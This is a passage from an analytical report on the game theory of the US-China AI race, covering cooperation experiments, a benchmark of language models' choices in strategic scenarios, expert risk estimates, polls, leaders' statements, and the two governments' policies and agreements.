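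### Cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices, to examine how often the prospect of retaliation leads people to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In most of these experiments, each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another, and people played several complete games, usually with a different partner for each game.

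By their seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% when it could not. The difference is in the direction theory predicts but smaller, because about half of the players still defected when cooperation could be an equilibrium. First-round cooperation also varied with the payoffs, at 87%, 70% and 30% in three versions that all had a 90% chance of another round.

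Much of the remaining variation depends on how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Cooperation was common only when players needed much less than 50% confidence. When they needed more than 50%, they cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once, even if cooperation was an equilibrium. The repeated version of Matrix 1 described earlier is in this second group, since it requires two-thirds confidence. A threat to race for ever may therefore deter cheating in theory but still fail to persuade either side to start cooperating.

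Experience has a large effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated first-round cooperation for one set of payoffs as follows.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to the chance of another round, but people who had played many games responded strongly, presumably because they had seen what happened to players who cooperated or cheated. The United States and China have long experience of bargaining with each other, but neither has been through a race to AGI before. If they behave like beginners, the prospect of future rounds will influence them less than repeated-game models imply.

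When people know which round is the last, cooperation tends to collapse near the end, whereas backward induction implies that it should never start.

### Role-played AI races

Role-play exercises are more realistic than controlled experiments, but less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies in an imagined race and can negotiate, invest or break their word. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported the facilitators' observations in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). They concluded that racing was destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation.

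Such exercises can reveal options that a two-by-two matrix leaves out, like the sabotage Abecassis watched, and they let people misunderstand each other in realistic ways. They are poor evidence of how often something would happen, because the designers decide how dangerous AI is, how quickly it advances and what each team can see. If they make an uncontrolled system likely to destroy everyone, cooperation will look essential. Participants also know that no one will hold them responsible for losing a real war.

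### Language models in named games

Researchers can run a language model through thousands of games cheaply. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into stories, each with the payoffs of a particular game.

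In one prisoner's dilemma, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both sides accept verifiable limits, they keep rough military parity. If only one accelerates, that side gains a decisive advantage in the air. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

Each model played both sides. The table shows how often six of the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt means that both sides cooperated.

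| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

(The chicken scores are slightly generous, because in some scenarios an outcome in which only one side gives way has the same combined payoff as joint restraint.)

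Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as theory predicts, cooperating often in the stag hunt and seldom in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better by defecting, than in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is stable. Their choices must therefore have depended on something other than the order of the payoffs, perhaps on how the stories described the harm.

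The models' choices depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and gave the models only the payoffs, the models defected, which is the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made the models less cooperative on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, though a few hardly changed. A policy adviser who asked a model about the AI race could get different advice depending on whether they presented it as a story or a payoff matrix.

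The researchers also tried to steer six of the models by adding text to the scenarios. The most effective addition, which described a trusted mediator privately recommending an action to each side, raised the share of good outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts helped a little overall but backfired in chicken. Once a model read that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight. Joint crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Theory predicts this effect when a state in chicken receives a credible promise of restraint.

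These scores are weak evidence about governments. A model has no country to defend and chooses once, based on a short text, without advisers, voters or a history with its opponent. Pairing different models lowered the scores by about six points on average. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones that may behave differently.

How the researchers built the benchmark is more relevant to the dispute over the AI race. They asked GPT-5.1 to list every one of six games that could plausibly describe each risk in the catalogue. It listed an average of three games for each of the 604 risks that involved several parties acting strategically. A general description of a rivalry usually fit more than one game, and only a ranking of the four outcomes made it a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The researcher supplies that ranking in an experiment, but for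 the United States and China it has to come from evidence about what the two governments want and what they think racing would bring.

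## Estimates of the payoffs by experts, leaders and publics

A government's ranking of the four outcomes depends on how likely it thinks a race is to end in disaster, how bad a disaster would be compared with victory, how much the winner would gain and how much the loser would suffer. Researchers have surveyed experts about the chance of disaster, but estimates of the other three are based mostly on argument.

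### The chance of disaster

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the newest expert figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts answered for a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

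| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A state deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger racing adds, so the gap between the two rows matters most. Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the two futures are defined by what AI can do and don't specify how carefully it is built, so the eight-point gap by 2100 is only a rough guide to the danger of racing.

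In the model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the contest is a stag hunt if a disaster would be more than (1 − *h*)/*h* times as bad as victory would be good, where *h* is the risk of disaster. At a 10% risk, this threshold is 9. If a joint pause still left a 2% risk, the threshold would rise to about 11, because pausing would remove less of the danger. A leader who looked no further than 2030 would see a 1% risk and a threshold of 99, so short horizons make the contest more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

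Earlier estimates vary much more. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

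Critics objected to the survey's framing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected an existential-risk perspective. The survey's lead researcher replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. The results also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event put nearly the same question to their audience, the average answer was 50.5% before the event began.

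Worried experts and sceptics still disagree about AI risk even when they work together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants from the two camps. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasting, put it at 0.12%.

Some well-known researchers have given their own estimates of the risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10–25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives two higher estimates, both for extinction.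 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The last column of the table applies the same formula to some of these estimates.

| Estimate | Risk | Stag hunt if a disaster outweighs victory by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the joint project | 0.12% | 832 times |
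| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 19 times |
| Median expert, rapid progress, 2026 | 10% | 9 times |
| Worried experts in the joint project | 20% | 4 times |
| Irving | 50% | 1 time |
| Williams | 70% | 0.4 times |

These people were not all estimating the same event. The model requires the risk if somebody builds superintelligence, and most of the figures don't measure that. For example, someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction from AI, but only a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, puts the risk from building it at 10%. Williams's estimate is suitably conditional, but it can't show how much a slowdown would help without a second estimate for a world with a slowdown.

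*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15% estimate, which covers a wider range of catastrophes than extinction, on three figures. The median forecast of extinction is around 5%, between 38% and 51.4% of surveyed researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in an older survey. The 15% is a reasonable guess, but the share of researchers who are worried is not a probability of disaster, and a merely "bad" outcome might not be worse than losing the race.

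*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also groups together harms of very different severity. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. That loss is about a third of 1% of annual US GDP, and few governments would give up a decisive lead to avoid it. The number of risks above 10% fell to five when the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions. This result is more useful, because a state might want to take precautions that take little time even if its rival doesn't.

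None of these estimates covers all the danger of a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would also make war more likely, by encouraging states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and by making them fear that the balance of power was about to shift. A forecaster might not count a nuclear war that began this way as a catastrophe caused by AI. The surveys also don't include separate questions about one country racing and both racing, so they can't show whether a second racer adds enough danger to turn the contest into chicken.

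### How bad a disaster would be

The figures above are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not of how bad it would be compared with how good victory would be. That comparison depends partly on what counts as a disaster. Suppose that a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and that the harm rises in proportion to the number of deaths. Extinction would then be 90 times as bad as victory would be good, and the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt would fall from 10% to 1.1%. It would fall further for a leader who also cared about the generations that would never be born.

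Political leaders may weigh the payoffs differently from researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition makes people more willing to risk extinction to avoid defeat. Its example is the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the danger it was in, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival.

A willingness to risk disaster to avoid losing the race doesn't show that a state would break an agreement to hold back, because under the agreement the alternative to racing is a mutual pause, not defeat. Suppose an official would accept a risk of disaster of up to 20% to win a race that the country would otherwise lose. If winning is worth 10 and losing −10, a disaster must be worth −90 to that official. But if both countries were already pausing, and the pause was worth 0, the same official should race only if the risk was below 10%.

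### How much the winner gains

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead in superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. He compared a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. His argument depends on how much AI would speed up other research. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at today's pace.

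Rendall and colleagues note that more than half the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the lead also has to be long enough to give a decisive advantage. At ten times the ordinary pace, Asia Society's estimate of a two- to three-month American lead amounts to roughly two years of ordinary progress, far short of the lead in the Gulf War case. The leader could still pull away if its AI began to improve itself before the rival's did, which is what most worries people who expect a decisive advantage.

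Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, list several reasons for doubt. New ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, a rival can steal the technology, and a nuclear power can take countermeasures.

Colin Kahl's essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the contest has no single finish line. American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10% for Chinese firms, but Chinese companies could still lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and in applying AI to factories and machines. Kahl therefore thinks the most likely result is two AI powers with different strengths. This convincingly describes the AI that companies sell today, but it would not reassure someone who thinks the first superintelligence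 could quickly overcome a rival's lead in robots or factories.

If Kahl is right, the effect on the game depends on what countries would lose by pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a joint pause still ends with one country winning safely. Under its formulas, with equal capabilities and low technological uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if losing to a safe winner is worth more than about 61% as much as winning. A country then prefers joint restraint to racing alone, even if a catastrophe would do it no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

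If a joint pause means that nobody gets the technology, a smaller winner's advantage can instead produce deadlock, in which both countries prefer a joint race to a joint pause. Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 because the loser also benefits from AI, a disaster is worth −100 and the risk of disaster is 5%. If each country is equally likely to win, a joint race is worth 0.7 to each on average, slightly more than the 0 from a joint pause.

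The value of victory also depends on how AI changes the winner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies will be too. This risk makes victory less valuable to someone who wants the United States to win to protect democracy, although the forecast doesn't show whether the risk would be greater if China won.

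### How bad defeat would be

Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed loser could still deter an invasion, which would limit how bad defeat could be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could let individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or carry out mass campaigns to undermine a society. He does not expect a rival's victory to be the main danger, and winning the race wouldn't protect a country from these attacks. If racing makes them more dangerous, it lowers the payoff from racing alone as well as from racing together, like the shared cost in RAND's model.

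The next table shows the effect of different views of defeat, assuming a 10% risk of disaster, a value of 10 for winning and −200 for a disaster. The game is a stag hunt in every row.

| Value of losing | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| −2 | 33% |
| −10 | 45% |
| −50 | 71% |
| −200 (as bad as a disaster) | 90% |

Someone persuaded by Fearon might choose one of the first two rows, and someone who expects the winner to rule the world might choose one of the last two. They could agree that the contest is a stag hunt and on how trustworthy China is, but still disagree about whether the United States should hold back.

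Mueller points out in the same collection that a government acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a state that feared being disarmed might strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead and what the lead is worth.

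### The perceptual dilemma

Cold War scholars had a similar problem with the nuclear arms race, because they often assumed that both superpowers ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) compared this ranking with the preferences expressed in survey answers from the US Senate and from a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and in American and Soviet political declarations.

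The evidence suggested what Plous called a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides liked joint disarmament best but each wrongly thought that the other would most like to be the only one with weapons.

Each side has the stag hunt payoffs in Matrix 2 but believes its rival has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in Matrix 1.

| | Its own payoffs | What it thinks the rival's payoffs are |
|---|---|---|
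| **Both restrain (R)** | 3 | 2 |
| **Races alone (T)** | 2 | 3 |
| **Both race (P)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Restrains alone (S)** | 0 | 0 |

Each side expects its rival to race, since racing is the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma. Its best reply is to race as well, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it could have had. Each then sees the other race, as it predicted, and has no reason to think it was wrong.

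This can happen even if neither side is certain of the other's payoffs. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and expects China to show restraint only if it doesn't have them. The United States then sees a 40% chance of Chinese restraint, which is below the 50% threshold in Matrix 2, so it races.

Plous's evidence was much better for the American side than for the Soviet one, because the stand-ins for Soviet leaders could report only what they thought those leaders wanted. If the Soviet leadership had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the Americans would have been right to suspect it, and the race would not have been a misunderstanding. The American answers are limited too, because a senator loses nothing by claiming to prefer disarmament and the Senate didn't run the arms programme. Both governments also had reason to say they favoured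 disarmament whether or not they did. Unlike Plous, Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace activists more often saw the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma.

Historians and political scientists still disagree about the Cold War, even with far more evidence than anyone has about AI. Jervis writes in *Psychology and Security* that he has given different answers over the years on whether each side's search for security drove the conflict. He thinks the basic question in most foreign policy disputes is whether hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is partly self-fulfilling. Both can be true, because states may adopt sharply conflicting goals to feel secure.

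In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested the idea in an experiment. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against a strategy that either kept to the status quo or took first steps towards disarmament. The status quo strategy sustained competition in both games. The first steps led to significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

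This is roughly what the theory predicts, since reassurance changes a rival's best choice in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. A state could therefore take a first cooperative step and learn something from its rival's response that it could not learn by continuing to race. The experiment can't show which game the superpowers were in, because Plous assigned the game to the participants.

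In September 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported analysts' warnings that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Overcoming distrust would be enough to prevent this only if both governments had stag hunt payoffs.

### Polls on an AI pause

To find out whether the United States and China are in a perceptual dilemma, a researcher would need to ask officials in both countries how they rank the four outcomes and how they think the other side ranks them. The researcher could learn most of this by asking officials whether their government would keep to a pause if it were sure the other was keeping to it, and whether it would race if it were sure the other was racing. An official who answers no to the first question and yes to the second has prisoner's dilemma or deadlock payoffs, and one who answers yes to both has stag hunt payoffs. The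 researcher would then need to ask the officials to predict the other side's answers.

None of the surveys described here does this for either government. The rankings in the dispute over the AI race come from arguments and modeling assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* collects polls of the American public. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60% supported the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that year, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% believed AI posed risks to humanity. In 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a halt, conducted the 2025 poll, and two of the paper's seven authors work there.

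These polls show that many Americans worry about AI and like the idea of holding back. But a person can support a pause and still have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, since both sides in that game prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The questions, as the paper describes them, also don't specify what China would do. Some respondents may have imagined a worldwide halt and others a halt only in the US, and they might rank those two outcomes very differently. Voters also don't decide whether a government keeps a secret project running.

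The paper argues that since 2023 people have come to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome, which would leave more room for cooperation. It cites these polls and researchers' letters and statements. But the questions differed between polls, so the change from 43% to 64% is not a trend. None of the polls measured opinion in China, and cooperation in a stag hunt requires concern in both countries.

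Forecasts of what governments will do are closer to the belief that matters in a stag hunt, the likelihood that the rival will show restraint. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A Chinese official should be cautious about using that figure to estimate American restraint, because a restriction by any of the three would count, and a government that stops a company from releasing a system can still use it and build a better one.

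### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump has said much more about winning than about losing control of AI. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote, and he insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His administration called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the AI Race". The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that Trump thought a smart president was enough to keep AI under control.

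In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI was important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that China should ensure it was safe, reliable and controllable.

Trump's and Xi's statements don't show that Trump has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or that Xi has those of a stag hunt. Trump's slogan means that winning is better than losing (T is higher than S), which is true in all four matrices, including the stag hunt. Xi's remarks suggest that he thinks AI could be dangerous, which lowers the value of an unsafe race. But they don't show whether he would give up an uncontested Chinese lead in return for joint restraint.

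Trump's confidence that the United States will stay ahead may be more informative, if it is sincere. In an illustrative case, a joint race carries a 5% risk of disaster, and winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −100. With equal chances of winning, a joint race is worth −5 to the United States, less than the 0 from a joint pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States thinks its chance of winning is above 76%, it prefers a joint race to a joint pause and has deadlock payoffs. At 90%, for example, a joint race is worth 2.6. A president who believed the American lead was secure might therefore see nothing to gain from an agreement, even one that China was certain to keep.

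Leaders choose their words for an audience. Trump may want to encourage American investors, reassure voters or discourage Chinese competitors, and Xi may want other countries to see China as responsible. A government that intended to race would have good reason to call for safe AI if this persuaded its rival to slow down, and one willing to hold back might talk about winning to get better terms. A leader can also mean different things by "AI" in different speeches, and a remark about chips or exports need not reflect a view on superintelligence.

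A similar objection applies to the heads of AI companies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has described superintelligence as probably the biggest danger to humanity's survival, and xAI's Elon Musk also regards AI as a basic threat to civilisation. Yet both run companies that build advanced AI. They may not mean what they say, or they may mean it and expect others to build the technology if they don't. In the second case, their decision to build shows that they would rather race than let a rival race alone, but not what they would do if the rival stopped.

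## What the conduct of the two governments shows

The conduct of governments is as hard to interpret as that of AI companies, because two racing states could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt where each expects the other to race.

### Behaviour that would distinguish the games

The games predict different behaviour in situations other than a joint race.

| Game | If the rival visibly holds back | If the rival keeps racing | If a verifiable agreement is on offer |
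|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Holds back | Races | Accepts |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Races | Races | Accepts if cheating carries a large enough penalty |
| **Deadlock** | Races | Races | Refuses |
| **Chicken** | Races | Holds back | Accepts with penalties, unless it expects the rival to yield anyway |

A state that matches its rival's restraint probably has stag hunt payoffs. A state that holds back while its rival races probably has chicken or harmony payoffs. A state that spends money on verification, or opens its laboratories to inspectors, is probably not in deadlock, because a state in deadlock gains nothing from an agreement.

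Any of these signs can be misleading. In a long relationship, a state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs may match its rival's restraint to avoid retaliation. A state in a stag hunt may hold back first to reassure its rival, as in Kydd's model. A state in deadlock may join talks to learn about its rival or to gain time.

A rough calculation shows how far each observation should shift an analyst's beliefs about US payoffs. Suppose the analyst initially thinks the United States is equally likely to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock or a stag hunt. The middle columns give invented probabilities for each observation in each game.

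| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Chance of a stag hunt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US races while China races | 100% | 100% | 80% | 29% |
| The US agrees to talks | 90% | 70% | 95% | 37% |
| The US keeps racing after inspectors confirm that China has stopped | 90% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| The US stops after inspectors confirm that China has stopped | 10% | 0% | 80% | 89% |

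The first two observations barely change the analyst's starting estimate of 33%, and nearly everything in the public record is one of those two kinds. Neither government has halted its most advanced AI work and let inspectors verify the halt, so nobody has seen how the other government would respond.

### American policy

Early in 2025, Trump rescinded an order by President Joe Biden that required AI companies to report on safety. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The plan aimed to remove barriers to innovation and cut red tape. But it also included some precautions, directing agencies to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research on controlling them.

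This record counts against chicken and harmony as models of the American side. The US government believes China is racing, and it has not slowed down in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a range of military systems and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully share human aims. He thus judged P to be higher than S, which is true in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

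Dropping the reporting requirement may reveal more. Reports take little time and, whatever China did, would help a government that feared losing control of AI. A government that gives them up may think the danger is small, which would suggest a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. But the administration was cutting regulation in many fields, and it may simply have disliked the rule.

Export controls are harder to interpret. The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with a 25% fee on sales.

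Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a state in a race. The loosening is odd for a government that expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole contest. But selling chips is not restraint in the sense used here, because it speeds up China's development without slowing America's. The government may have wanted the revenue, or it may have wanted Chinese companies to depend on American technology, which Babic and Wong also see as a benefit of the sales.

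China also did not respond as if it had received a valuable concession. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 while China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. A state might refuse to rely on a supplier that could cut it off because it was preparing for a long race, or only because it wanted to protect its economy.

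On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened policy again, issuing a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

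A state might want to hold a rival back in any of these games. In a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, it would do so to extend its lead. In a stag hunt, it might do so because it expected the rival to race, or because a longer lead would leave more time for safety work. The controls would be better evidence of restraint if the United States had used the time gained to slow its own companies. Instead, at the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

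### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2017, a State Council plan set China the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But AI Plus, a programme announced in August 2025, is mostly about getting AI used. It aims to have AI devices and software agents in 70% of their potential applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government can pursue both goals without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

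China's state spending fits a policy of self-reliance at least as well as a sprint. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The four largest American cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. That money is private and not all of it pays for AI, but it helps explain why American companies control so much more computing power than Chinese ones.

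Chinese safety rules are stricter than American federal ones in some respects. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. However, the rules are largely about content, and they exempt systems that a developer uses only internally, including any advanced system being developed in secret. The rules show that the government is willing to delay products for political and safety reasons, but it might not delay a system it considered decisive.

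Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher they quote, goes further and argues that US-associated actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of these actors may believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from light regulation, and Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier interest groups that overstated foreign threats.

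Open-weight releases support this view. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone can run and study them. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have good reason to stop these releases. But publishing also suits a company that is behind, because it attracts users and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices. A company or government could also publish one system and hide a better one.

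There is some evidence on the other side. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson also describe Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. One would expect this from firms in a hurry to catch up, but it doesn't show that the state directed them or that superintelligence was the goal.

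China's lack of visible racing may also reflect limited computing power. It has about a tenth of the world's total and might be unable to run the largest projects even if its leaders wanted to. How it uses any additional chips would be better evidence of its intentions than what it does without them. Putting most of them into a few very large training runs would suggest a race for the most capable system, while spreading them across factories, hospitals and consumer services would fit AI Plus.

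But if Rendall and colleagues are right that China could race harder and has chosen not to, the United States has been racing against a rival that is holding back. A state with stag hunt payoffs would do this only if it misjudged its rival. American officials may believe that China is racing, in which case the two countries could be in something like Plous's perceptual dilemma. Or they may know that China is holding back and prefer to win, as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and their public behaviour would be the same in both cases.

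If China held back while the United States raced, it might fear a joint race, as in chicken. It might instead doubt that superintelligence is near, or expect to copy the leader cheaply. In either of the last two cases, it would be sacrificing nothing for safety and could start racing as soon as its leaders changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race might itself change their minds.

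### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks but issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject of AI at three meetings in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials argue in the same article that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even a government in deadlock would want that insight, so agreeing to talk is weak evidence that a government wants restraint.

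Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal from those talks for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, which ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments instead published matching commitments to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

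The White House's text of these commitments refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council's refers to an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two countries have begun to negotiate over systems far more capable than people.

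The dialogue existed by 11 November, when Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech by Bessent, but the two sides were still setting up the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that they plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Of all these steps, this exchange comes closest to investing in verification, because inspectors can't check a limit on dangerous abilities until both sides accept a way to measure them. But each country could also use better tests to improve its own systems, and neither has to let the other test anything.

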